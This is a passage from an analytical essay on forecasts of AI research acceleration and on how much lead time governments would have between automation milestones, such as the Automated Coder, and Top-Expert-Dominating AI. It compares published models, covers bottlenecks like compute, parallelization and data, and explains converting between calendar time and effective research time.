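These numbers imply a lead time. Software has recently supplied about half of all progress, so with computing power fixed, software must improve six times as fast as before to triple the overall pace, and 20 times as fast to raise it tenfold. The model treats each doubling of the initial jump between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the jump alone has a 60% chance of reaching sixfold and a 17% chance of reaching 20-fold. These chances are so close to the headline results that the jump probably accounts for much of them. If so, the most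 likely lead time from full automation to a threefold pace is zero. With every parameter at its median, overall progress starts at four times the recent pace, rises a little and then slows as r falls below 1, so it never reaches tenfold.

A jump on a single day is artificial, but Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion also held in a version where AI gradually speeds up research before the jump.

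### Research taste and the length of each stage

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 calculation with the AI Futures Model. Davidson and Houlden had relied mainly on trends in efficiency. Kokotajlo's team focused instead on research taste, because they expect better choices of experiment to drive any intelligence explosion once AI has automated coding.

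The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, so it determines when the interval starts.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if AI already has good research taste when it takes over the coding, or if its taste improves quickly. A shortage of experiment compute makes it longer.

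In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but each further improvement takes more research to find, and the length of the stage depends mostly on which effect is stronger. With Lifland's median parameters, the second effect is stronger, so if nothing else improved, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20% longer than the one before. In the AI 2027 calculation, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. Most of the change comes from the new parameter for how fast taste improves, which was estimated from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability at other skills.

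Lifland is very unsure of this parameter. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 calculation. The new model also includes growth in the company's computing power, so a weak feedback loop delays superintelligence without ruling it out. The third stage lasts months in some simulations, while in others the explosion stops before reaching superintelligence, which then comes only after the company adds more chips.

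With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under one year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's automation of chip design, chip production and other parts of the economy. Lifland thinks this automation could bring superintelligence within three years even where better research taste alone would not.

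The median changes a lot as a result. The model's own median is above three years. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported medians of about two years for Lifland and about one year for Kokotajlo. Both start from the same model but disagree about its inputs. If detection and response take ten months, as in the earlier example, Lifland's median leaves a government fourteen months of usable lead time after the Automated Coder. But Lifland also gives a 30% chance that the interval is less than a year, which would leave the government less than two months or make its response late.

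In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model in August so that a company has to train a new system before better software makes its AI more capable. Ord calls this delay generation time. The change slowed the takeoff with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters and made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also set limits by hand on the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In a quarter of the simulations, the minimum was six months, to allow for bottlenecks that no idealised model includes. Halstead drew the maximum at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because automated chipmaking would probably prevent a very long takeoff.

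The AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its lead times are therefore the warning a government would have if nobody slowed development down.

### Why published dates can't simply be subtracted

Subtracting one published forecast date from another can give a badly wrong lead time. In AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Those dates are three years apart, but Lifland's median for the gap was about 1.25 years.

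A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2, 5 or 12 years, and the second follows six months, one year or six years later, also with equal probability. The median arrival of the first is year 5, and the median gap is one year. The nine equally likely arrival times for the second are 2.5, 3, 5.5, 6, 8, 11, 12.5, 13 and 18 years, so its median arrival is year 8. The two medians are three years apart, even though the gap is probably a year or less. The possibility of a six-year delay makes the second milestone's median arrival later without changing the median gap.

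Anyone who plans around the difference between two medians may therefore expect much more warning than the forecaster does. For Lifland's forecasts, the error would be 21 months, about twice the time that detection and response took in the earlier example.

### What the dates of November 2026 imply

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November, moved the forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and the authors interpreted this as a speedup multiple of 1.7 from AI alone. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their probabilities of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

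They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in six ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line until AI's research taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's index of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale | July or December 2027 |
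| Apply a toy model by Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if a software-driven explosion happens | During 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations ignore the feedback from automation, so they probably predict progress that is too slow. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would bias the forecasts in the other direction. Several of the six results rely on figures from a single company, so they are less independent than they look.

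The filtered model does include the feedback, and it gives predictions beyond the first milestone. I expect its results to be the least stable, judging by the August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. Filtering discards almost every simulation and keeps a few extreme ones, from a model that had just made a large error. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, which implies a less abrupt rise, made the predictions slower.

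The forecasts imply at least a 35% to 65% chance that the gap between the two milestones is at most a little over a year. No company had a Superhuman AI Researcher when the update appeared, and an AI as good as top experts at virtually everything is presumably also good enough to take over AI research. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028, the gap therefore can't be longer than that.

Their actual probabilities should be higher, because the first milestone might slip past 2027. Suppose one author gives a 75% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance to Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year. Then in two thirds of the cases where the first arrives in 2027, the second arrives in the same year. If the first arrives in July, the gap in those cases is at most six months. A government that waited for the first milestone and then took ten months to respond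 would be at least four months too late for the second.

Critics of the update disagree with different parts of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI to follow quickly whenever it comes. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the short gap between the two milestones, arguing that METR studied how far AI has automated AI research, so its evidence doesn't show how fast an automated researcher would master other fields, where progress may depend on collecting outside data. Tadepalli is right about the evidence. The short gap comes from the structure of the AI Futures Model, which treats general ability as a further milestone of AI research and translates one into the other only roughly.

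### The lead times compared

| Forecast | From | To | Central lead time | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 months | 0 to 12 months (80% interval) |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 13 months | 3 months to over 70 years (80% interval) |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Full automation | Threefold overall pace | Probably none | About 60% chance that the initial jump is enough |
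| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Full automation | Tenfold overall pace | Not reached with median parameters | About 17% chance that the initial jump is enough |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's parameters | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 to early 2026 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 30% under 1 year, 20% over about 10 |
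| Lifland's own view, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 1.25 years | |
| Kokotajlo's own view, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 1 year | |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Probably under a year | At least 35–65% for little more than a year |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Full automation, at today's pace | Tenfold pace | 17 months | |

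The apparent contradiction between the two entries for full automation and tenfold pace mostly reflects different starting conditions. Davidson and Houlden begin with the jump, so less acceleration is left for the feedback loop to produce. Unlike Chan and colleagues, they also include limits to software and a fixed supply of experiment compute. These two assumptions about how the world works explain why one model reaches tenfold pace and the other, at its medians, does not.

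The forecasts also define their milestones differently. Davidson and Houlden regard their fully automated researcher as less capable than AI 2027's Superhuman AI Researcher and closer to its superhuman coder, because 30 average researchers are worth much less than 30 copies of the best one. If so, the two forecasts start from similar AI and expect a similar initial speedup, eightfold in one and fivefold in the other. "Superintelligence" also has several meanings. Tadepalli uses it for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and Mowshowitz sometimes includes a Superhuman AI Researcher, whereas the AI Futures Project reserves it for something well beyond both. "Superintelligence in 2027" could therefore refer to any of three events, which might be years apart.

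Other disagreements remain even when forecasts use the same definitions. The AI Futures Project compared its new model with the AI 2027 calculation for the interval from superhuman coder to superintelligence, and found only a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the older median. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an intelligence explosion faster than that median at roughly 20%. These forecasts differ because they disagree about the strength of the feedback loop, which is r in the growth equation. Forecasts of the later milestones also depend on whether skill at AI research carries over to everything else, a question Tadepalli raises.

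### How earlier forecasts have held up

Nobody can check the accuracy of the interval forecasts yet, because no company has reached even the Automated Coder milestone. The forecasters' track record in predicting dates and the pace of progress is the nearest substitute.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that the year in AI 2027's title was their single most likely year and that their medians were later, though people often remember the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. Kokotajlo's median for general human-level AI was 2028 at publication and had moved to 2030 by early 2026.

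The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after agentic coding had improved faster than they expected. By August, his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2070. Also in August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later, all the authors thought it would likely arrive in 2027.

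The main reason for the earlier delay in the forecast was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and that estimate now looks doubtful. With median parameters, the change of model in December 2025 moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, and the lower estimate accounted for about two of those five years. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 in February 2026, they found progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the research speedup was among those that had fallen behind. By August the overall pace was between 70% and 90%. But if METR's estimate is right, the research speedup in November was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

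Most other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

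In the AI Futures Model, an earlier Automated Coder tends to mean a shorter interval, because the conditions that bring it forward also tend to speed up what follows. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a feedback loop stronger than the one in the AI 2027 calculation, compared with 17% of all simulations. A government that expects the milestone soon should therefore plan for less warning than the overall medians. Kokotajlo is not sure that the correlation is real, because if coding takes longer to automate, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

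## Reasons the interval could be much longer, or acceleration might not come

Most of these forecasts expect the feedback loop to become strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating, but that might take many years or never happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the loop has to be for self-sustaining acceleration, the earliest of the proposed end points.

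### How strong the loop has to be

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better software on AI > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r, the return to research, to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where gaining one point requires software that is about 15% more efficient. New ideas then become harder to find, and when r is 1, keeping up the same pace takes about 15% more research effort. So progress accelerates only if a model that is one point better adds more than 15% to a company's research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if the new model had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

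Each point probably raised staff productivity by less than 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported was real, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. At 15% a point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

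The true average was probably below 9%, because the staff's estimate is very likely too high and because research effort also depends on computing power, which uplift doesn't increase. But an average over 16 points hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been worth more lately. The threshold also depends on r. It falls to 11% if r is 1.39, the value behind the 17-month calculation, and to 8% if r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, in which case even 9% would be enough. The calculation also predates METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled.

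Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Each bottleneck would weaken the loop in a different way, and some would lengthen the interval much more than others.

### Experiments need chips

Testing an idea about AI usually requires training a model, so a company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips might have most of them waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. In the function that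 Whitfill and Wu use, if compute and labour start out equally important, that ceiling is twice the initial effort when σ is 0.5, five times when it is 0.7 and 16 times when it is 0.8, so a tenfold pace would be impossible in the first two cases.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other, from 27 company-years of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of compute wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

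They then measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still paid for the experiments instead of replacing them with staff. On this measure σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

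Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The second estimate is supposed to measure how companies adjust the number of large experiments, but the fixed ratio sets that number by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's experiments took nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was. The first estimate also drops to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way, though the shortfall is within the margin of error.

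Tom Davidson is among the more optimistic researchers on this question. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to allow for a fixed supply of experiment compute, where Ho and Whitfill divided it by three. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that more research could improve these predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from experiments a thousandth of the full size doesn't affect whether an explosion happens if that fraction stays fixed, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

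The size of the correction greatly affects lead time. With λ = 1 and the other assumptions of the 17-month calculation, going from 1x to 10x takes 12 months if r is 1.89 and 21 months if r is 1.39. Cutting r by a quarter, as Davidson and Houlden do, lengthens these times to 20 months and about 12 years. Dividing r by three takes it below 1 in both cases, so the acceleration never comes. As an easy way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

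Training compute might be a separate limit, because some algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others in which pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop making AI more capable once they needed more chips than were available for training. However, companies may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more chips every year. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for other methods.

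In practice the stock of chips isn't fixed, because revenue from AI pays for more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this wider loop, in which research in one sector helps other sectors and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth towards infinity in finite time, within six years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives 5 to 20 years for the slower loops and a few months for the software loop. A compute bottleneck might therefore lengthen the interval from months to years without preventing the acceleration. Local opposition to data centres could slow the acceleration further. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers cancelled at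 least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after pushback.

### Tasks that only people can do

If AI does 90% of research and people do the rest, the people's share can limit how fast the research progresses. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some share of the many tasks that make up AI research, but even unlimited AI labour on those tasks can't fully make up for slow progress on the others. How far it can make up for them depends on another elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. The table shows the resulting ceiling on research capacity, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, for no substitution and for an elasticity of 0.61, the value Tadepalli considers most plausible.

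| Share of research tasks AI can do | Ceiling with no substitution | Ceiling with an elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 6x |
| 80% | 5x | 62x |
| 90% | 10x | 370x |
| 99% | 100x | 130,000x |

In the middle column, a tenfold pace isn't possible until AI can do at least 90% of the tasks. In the right-hand column, people hardly limit the pace by that point, and other limits would slow progress first.

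To estimate how fast the automated share of work grows, Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. Software accounts for 46% of the growth in the time horizon, and only that part would continue with a fixed stock of chips. At recent rates of software progress, going from 90% of tasks to 99% would then take about two years, or less if progress accelerated along the way. In 85% of the simulations, the automated share grows fast enough to sustain an explosion. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the wider economy, where bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast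 enough.

These results depend heavily on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes. A researcher can choose a good direction in a minute, and an AI that can work for a week might still choose badly. The economist Tom Cunningham and the computer scientist Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples, where AI is cheaper than people but can reach only the low ones. *Does AI speed up research?* uses this model to estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to the best algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth, because the first run had already found the improvements the agent could reach.

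The estimate predates the steep rise in Anthropic's index of automation, so agents can probably do more now. But if the last few tasks need a kind of judgement that doesn't improve along with time horizons, the two-year figure is too short. Nobody has data on which tasks those would be.

### How many researchers can work at once

The growth equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

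Trammell therefore adds a second requirement, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate and combine their results. An example is the software Anthropic uses to run teams of agents. The current level of this technology limits how many researchers can be useful at once. If this limit rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual model still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion would be delayed. If it rises slowly enough, the explosion would not happen, and AI progress would be faster than before but no longer accelerating.

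Suppose that, in the growth equation, λ is 1, r is 1.39 and companies have as many AI researchers as they can use from the beginning. If that limit rises in proportion to the number of researchers, accelerating from 1x to 10x takes 21 months. If it rises by only 0.9% for every 1% more researchers, the same acceleration takes 32 months, and at 0.8% it takes six years. Below about 0.72%, progress doesn't accelerate. A small difference in how well AI agents cooperate could add years to the lead time.

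Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the limit on how many can usefully work on a problem at once may jump when they replace people. They also won't leave to found competitors, and each one can get smarter. But copies of a model currently tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of having many. Hardly anyone has measured the limit, so Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

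### Training time

More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but within each experiment many calculations have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Trammell points out that only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens the time this sequence takes. This constraint is most extreme in large training runs.

As calculated earlier, if every doubling of software quality needed its own three-month run, the pace could never rise above one and a half times its initial value. The delay to a particular capability that worries a government would be smaller. A system nine doublings away would arrive after about 29 months instead of 17, or after 20 months if companies could fit two doublings into every three months.

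Improving models after their main training and shortening training runs would both reduce the delay from training time, but Chan and colleagues caution that nobody knows how far either method can go. If the interval is measured to a capability milestone, training time looks like the least serious of these bottlenecks, because the delay is about a year even without a workaround.

### Fields without checkable answers

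AI companies have relied heavily on internet text and demonstrations by human experts to train their models. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI that outperforms them. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly avoided this problem by having models make many attempts and learn from those that succeed. The method also suits AI research, where an agent can often test a change and see within hours whether training got faster, whereas a biologist may wait months for a result that might still be ambiguous.

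Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms and the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so it could accelerate sharply while progress in medicine, law or management stayed close to its old pace.

Lead time depends heavily on the choice of end point. A lack of data from other fields would hardly delay a tenfold speedup in AI research, but it could add years between a Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If mastering some field takes two years of new laboratory results, Top-Expert-Dominating AI must come at least two years after data collection starts, however fast AI research becomes.

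The split might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has come to expect something similar. He was sceptical in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* because human expert data seemed to underlie most AI progress, but by November, after watching AI advance in fields with checkable answers, he expected it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He still holds that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive in real jobs (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). An AI that could learn on the job as people do would need much less data from each field, so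 the length of the delay probably depends on how soon automated researchers can produce one.

### Ege Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, expects some of these bottlenecks to last a long time. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation, presumably of work in general, is 2040.

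Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The longer forecast follows if AI can do such things yet be unable to do whole jobs. Erdil has argued that acting competently as a general agent is much harder than the specialised skills at which AI excels. Erdil also co-wrote the computer chess study with the r estimate of 0.83, which is low enough for a software-driven acceleration to fade. If progress mostly needs more chips, more data and wider use of AI, the slower economic loop determines its speed.

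Erdil's forecasts have moved closer to Kokotajlo's. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu put their timelines at 2045 or later. They expected explosive economic growth but did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. Erdil now gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which is a large change. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that society needs a plan either way.

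Forecasters in older surveys gave similarly low odds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters a median 8% chance, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Both groups had less evidence of automation than Erdil has now, and experts and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress.

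### When a milestone comes years early, or announces nothing

If Erdil's median estimate is right, an early milestone would still come, perhaps soon, but the event it was meant to warn of would be far away. Suppose that the Automated Coder arrives in January 2028 and AI as good as top experts at virtually everything arrives in January 2040. A government that took ten months to detect the milestone and respond would have its measures in place more than eleven years early. It could have waited for a later milestone, but it couldn't have known that in January 2028. Keeping strict measures in force for eleven years would also be a far greater burden than keeping them for one.

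In other cases, no rapid acceleration follows the milestone. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of progress, but research effort is then limited by compute. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so the pace falls again. Under the growth equation with λ = 1, r = 1.39 and a fixed stock of chips, the pace returns to its original level in four and a half months. If the company's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's AI chips, the pace falls more slowly but is still down to 1.1 times its original level after ten months. A government that set its trigger at a doubled pace, and again needed ten months to act, would start to restrain AI research after most of the speedup had disappeared.

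Cunningham and colleagues describe another false alarm, a "growth spurt", which can satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts. AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much faster than others, especially those where it can check results easily. If training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the company can report a hundredfold gain in that part. But the total compute needed falls only by about half, and further improvements to the same part save almost nothing. Other spurts end because there was little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

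Which milestones are misleading depends on the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is experiments, staff can accurately report a large uplift while overall progress barely speeds up, so a trigger based on uplift would go off too early. If it is a few tasks that only people can do, the share of work automated would be misleading, because the last few per cent would take most of the time. If it is data from other fields, a Superhuman AI Researcher would be a reliable sign of faster AI research, but governments might still have years before AI rivals top experts in every field.

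## Calendar time and effective research time

Even with the right milestone, a government can misjudge how long it has, because "two years" can mean two different things once progress speeds up. If an adviser tells a minister that AI is two years away from being able to shut down a power grid without human help, the adviser may mean that such a system will exist in two calendar years. The adviser may instead mean that the gap between today's systems and what the attack requires is about as large as two years of progress at the old pace. The two claims are equivalent if that pace continues, but if progress becomes four times faster, the gap will close in six months.

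The same confusion affects claims about companies. If a company is "two years ahead" of a rival at the old pace of progress, and the rival now progresses four times as fast, the rival will reach the leader's present level in six months.

### Adding up the speedup multiple

Effective research time is progress expressed as the time it would have taken at the earlier, unaccelerated pace. To calculate it, multiply each stretch of calendar time by the speedup multiple during that stretch, then add up the results. Three months at twice the old pace and three more at four times the old pace make 6 + 12 = 18 months of effective research time in half a year. If the multiple m changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

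effective research time = ∫ m dt

In the closed-form model of the feedback loop, m rises at the rate θgm², so m dt equals dm/(θgm). Integrating from m₁ to m₂ gives:

effective research time = ln(m₂/m₁) / (θg)

With θg at 0.060 a month, as in the 17-month calculation, going from 2x to 10x takes ln(5)/0.060, or about 27 months of effective research time. This takes about 6.7 calendar months, so progress averages four times its old pace. Counting doublings also gives about 27 months, because software quality has to double about six times and each doubling used to take 4.5 months.

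Because the relationship is logarithmic, every doubling of the pace requires the same amount of progress, 11.5 months' worth. Going from 1x to 2x takes 8.3 calendar months, but going from 5x to 10x takes only 1.7. By the time half of the 27 months of progress has occurred, a government has used more than two thirds of its calendar time.

### Which clock a process runs on

AI capabilities advance mostly with effective research time, since they depend on how much research has gone into them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a simple model of this, in which an AI system's time horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too, so a level that was two years away becomes four years away. This shows why a date alone is a poor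 predictor of capability. The model assumes there is no software-driven intelligence explosion, so it can't be used to estimate how much research could speed up.

Legislatures and courts work in calendar time, because parliaments have recesses, defendants have a right to prepare, and many notice periods last a fixed number of days. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as an example of fast legislation. The US Congress passed it about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. If AI progress were four times as fast as before, eight months would bring 32 months' worth of progress at the old pace, and legislators who had studied the best models at the start would be voting on rules for very different ones.

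Construction also takes calendar time, and large projects can take longer than small ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that as computing projects grow, the wait between starting one and using it will lengthen. Longer waits would also slow progress in AI capabilities, but only to the extent that it depends on new chips. Similarly, AI might design a vaccine in a day, but a factory would still have to make and test each batch, and a clinical trial would have to wait for people's immune systems to respond.

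Safety research falls somewhere in between. AI can write the code for a safety experiment as readily as for any other, so that part of the work speeds up along with other AI research. But people also need to watch how a model behaves over time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that short tests may miss problems that involve swarms of agents, long tasks or memory.

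Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that some safety research can't start until models are capable enough. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or to act coherently as agents, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks that with an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The AI Futures Project disagrees, partly about how much safety research can be done in a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the safety research.

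AI assistance also speeds up only part of administrative work. If hearings, notice periods and recruitment account for five of the ten months for detection and response in the earlier example, and AI makes everything else four times as fast, the total drops to 6.25 months. If the pace is already at 2x and will reach 10x in 6.7 months, the government has less than two weeks left. Even if AI did its part instantly, the hearings, notice periods and recruitment would still take five months.

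### Reading a margin on the wrong clock

Suppose the pace of AI progress has already doubled when officials learn that a dangerous capability is 27 months away at the past pace. They allow ten months for detection and response and conclude that they have 17 months to spare. If the pace then rises as in the closed-form model, the capability arrives in 6.7 months, and their measures take effect more than three months too late. The officials judged the technology and the length of the procedure correctly, but they subtracted ten calendar months from 27 months of effective research time.

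To convert a margin of M months at the old pace into calendar time, solve the formula for effective research time for m₂ and put the result into the formula for calendar time:

t = (1 − e^(−θgM)) / (m₁θg)

The table does this for a margin of 24 months. The accelerating paths use the exponents from the 17-month calculation, and the fading path uses the estimate of r from computer chess.

| Path of the speedup multiple | Calendar time for 24 months of old-pace progress | Usable lead time after ten months of lags |
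|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1x | 24 months | 14 months |
| Starts at 2x and fades (r = 0.83, λ = 1) | 18 months | 8 months |
| Starts at 1x and accelerates (r = 1.39, λ = 1.40) | 13 months | 3 months |
| Stays at 2x | 12 months | 2 months |
| Starts at 2x and accelerates (r = 1.39, λ = 1.40) | 6.4 months | −3.6 months |

Knowing the present multiple isn't enough, as the three paths that start at 2x show. Dividing 24 months by two gives the right answer only if the pace stays at 2x. The formula also becomes unreliable for very large margins. From a starting pace of 2x, it converts a ten-year margin to 8.3 months, because the equation has a vertical asymptote at about that point.

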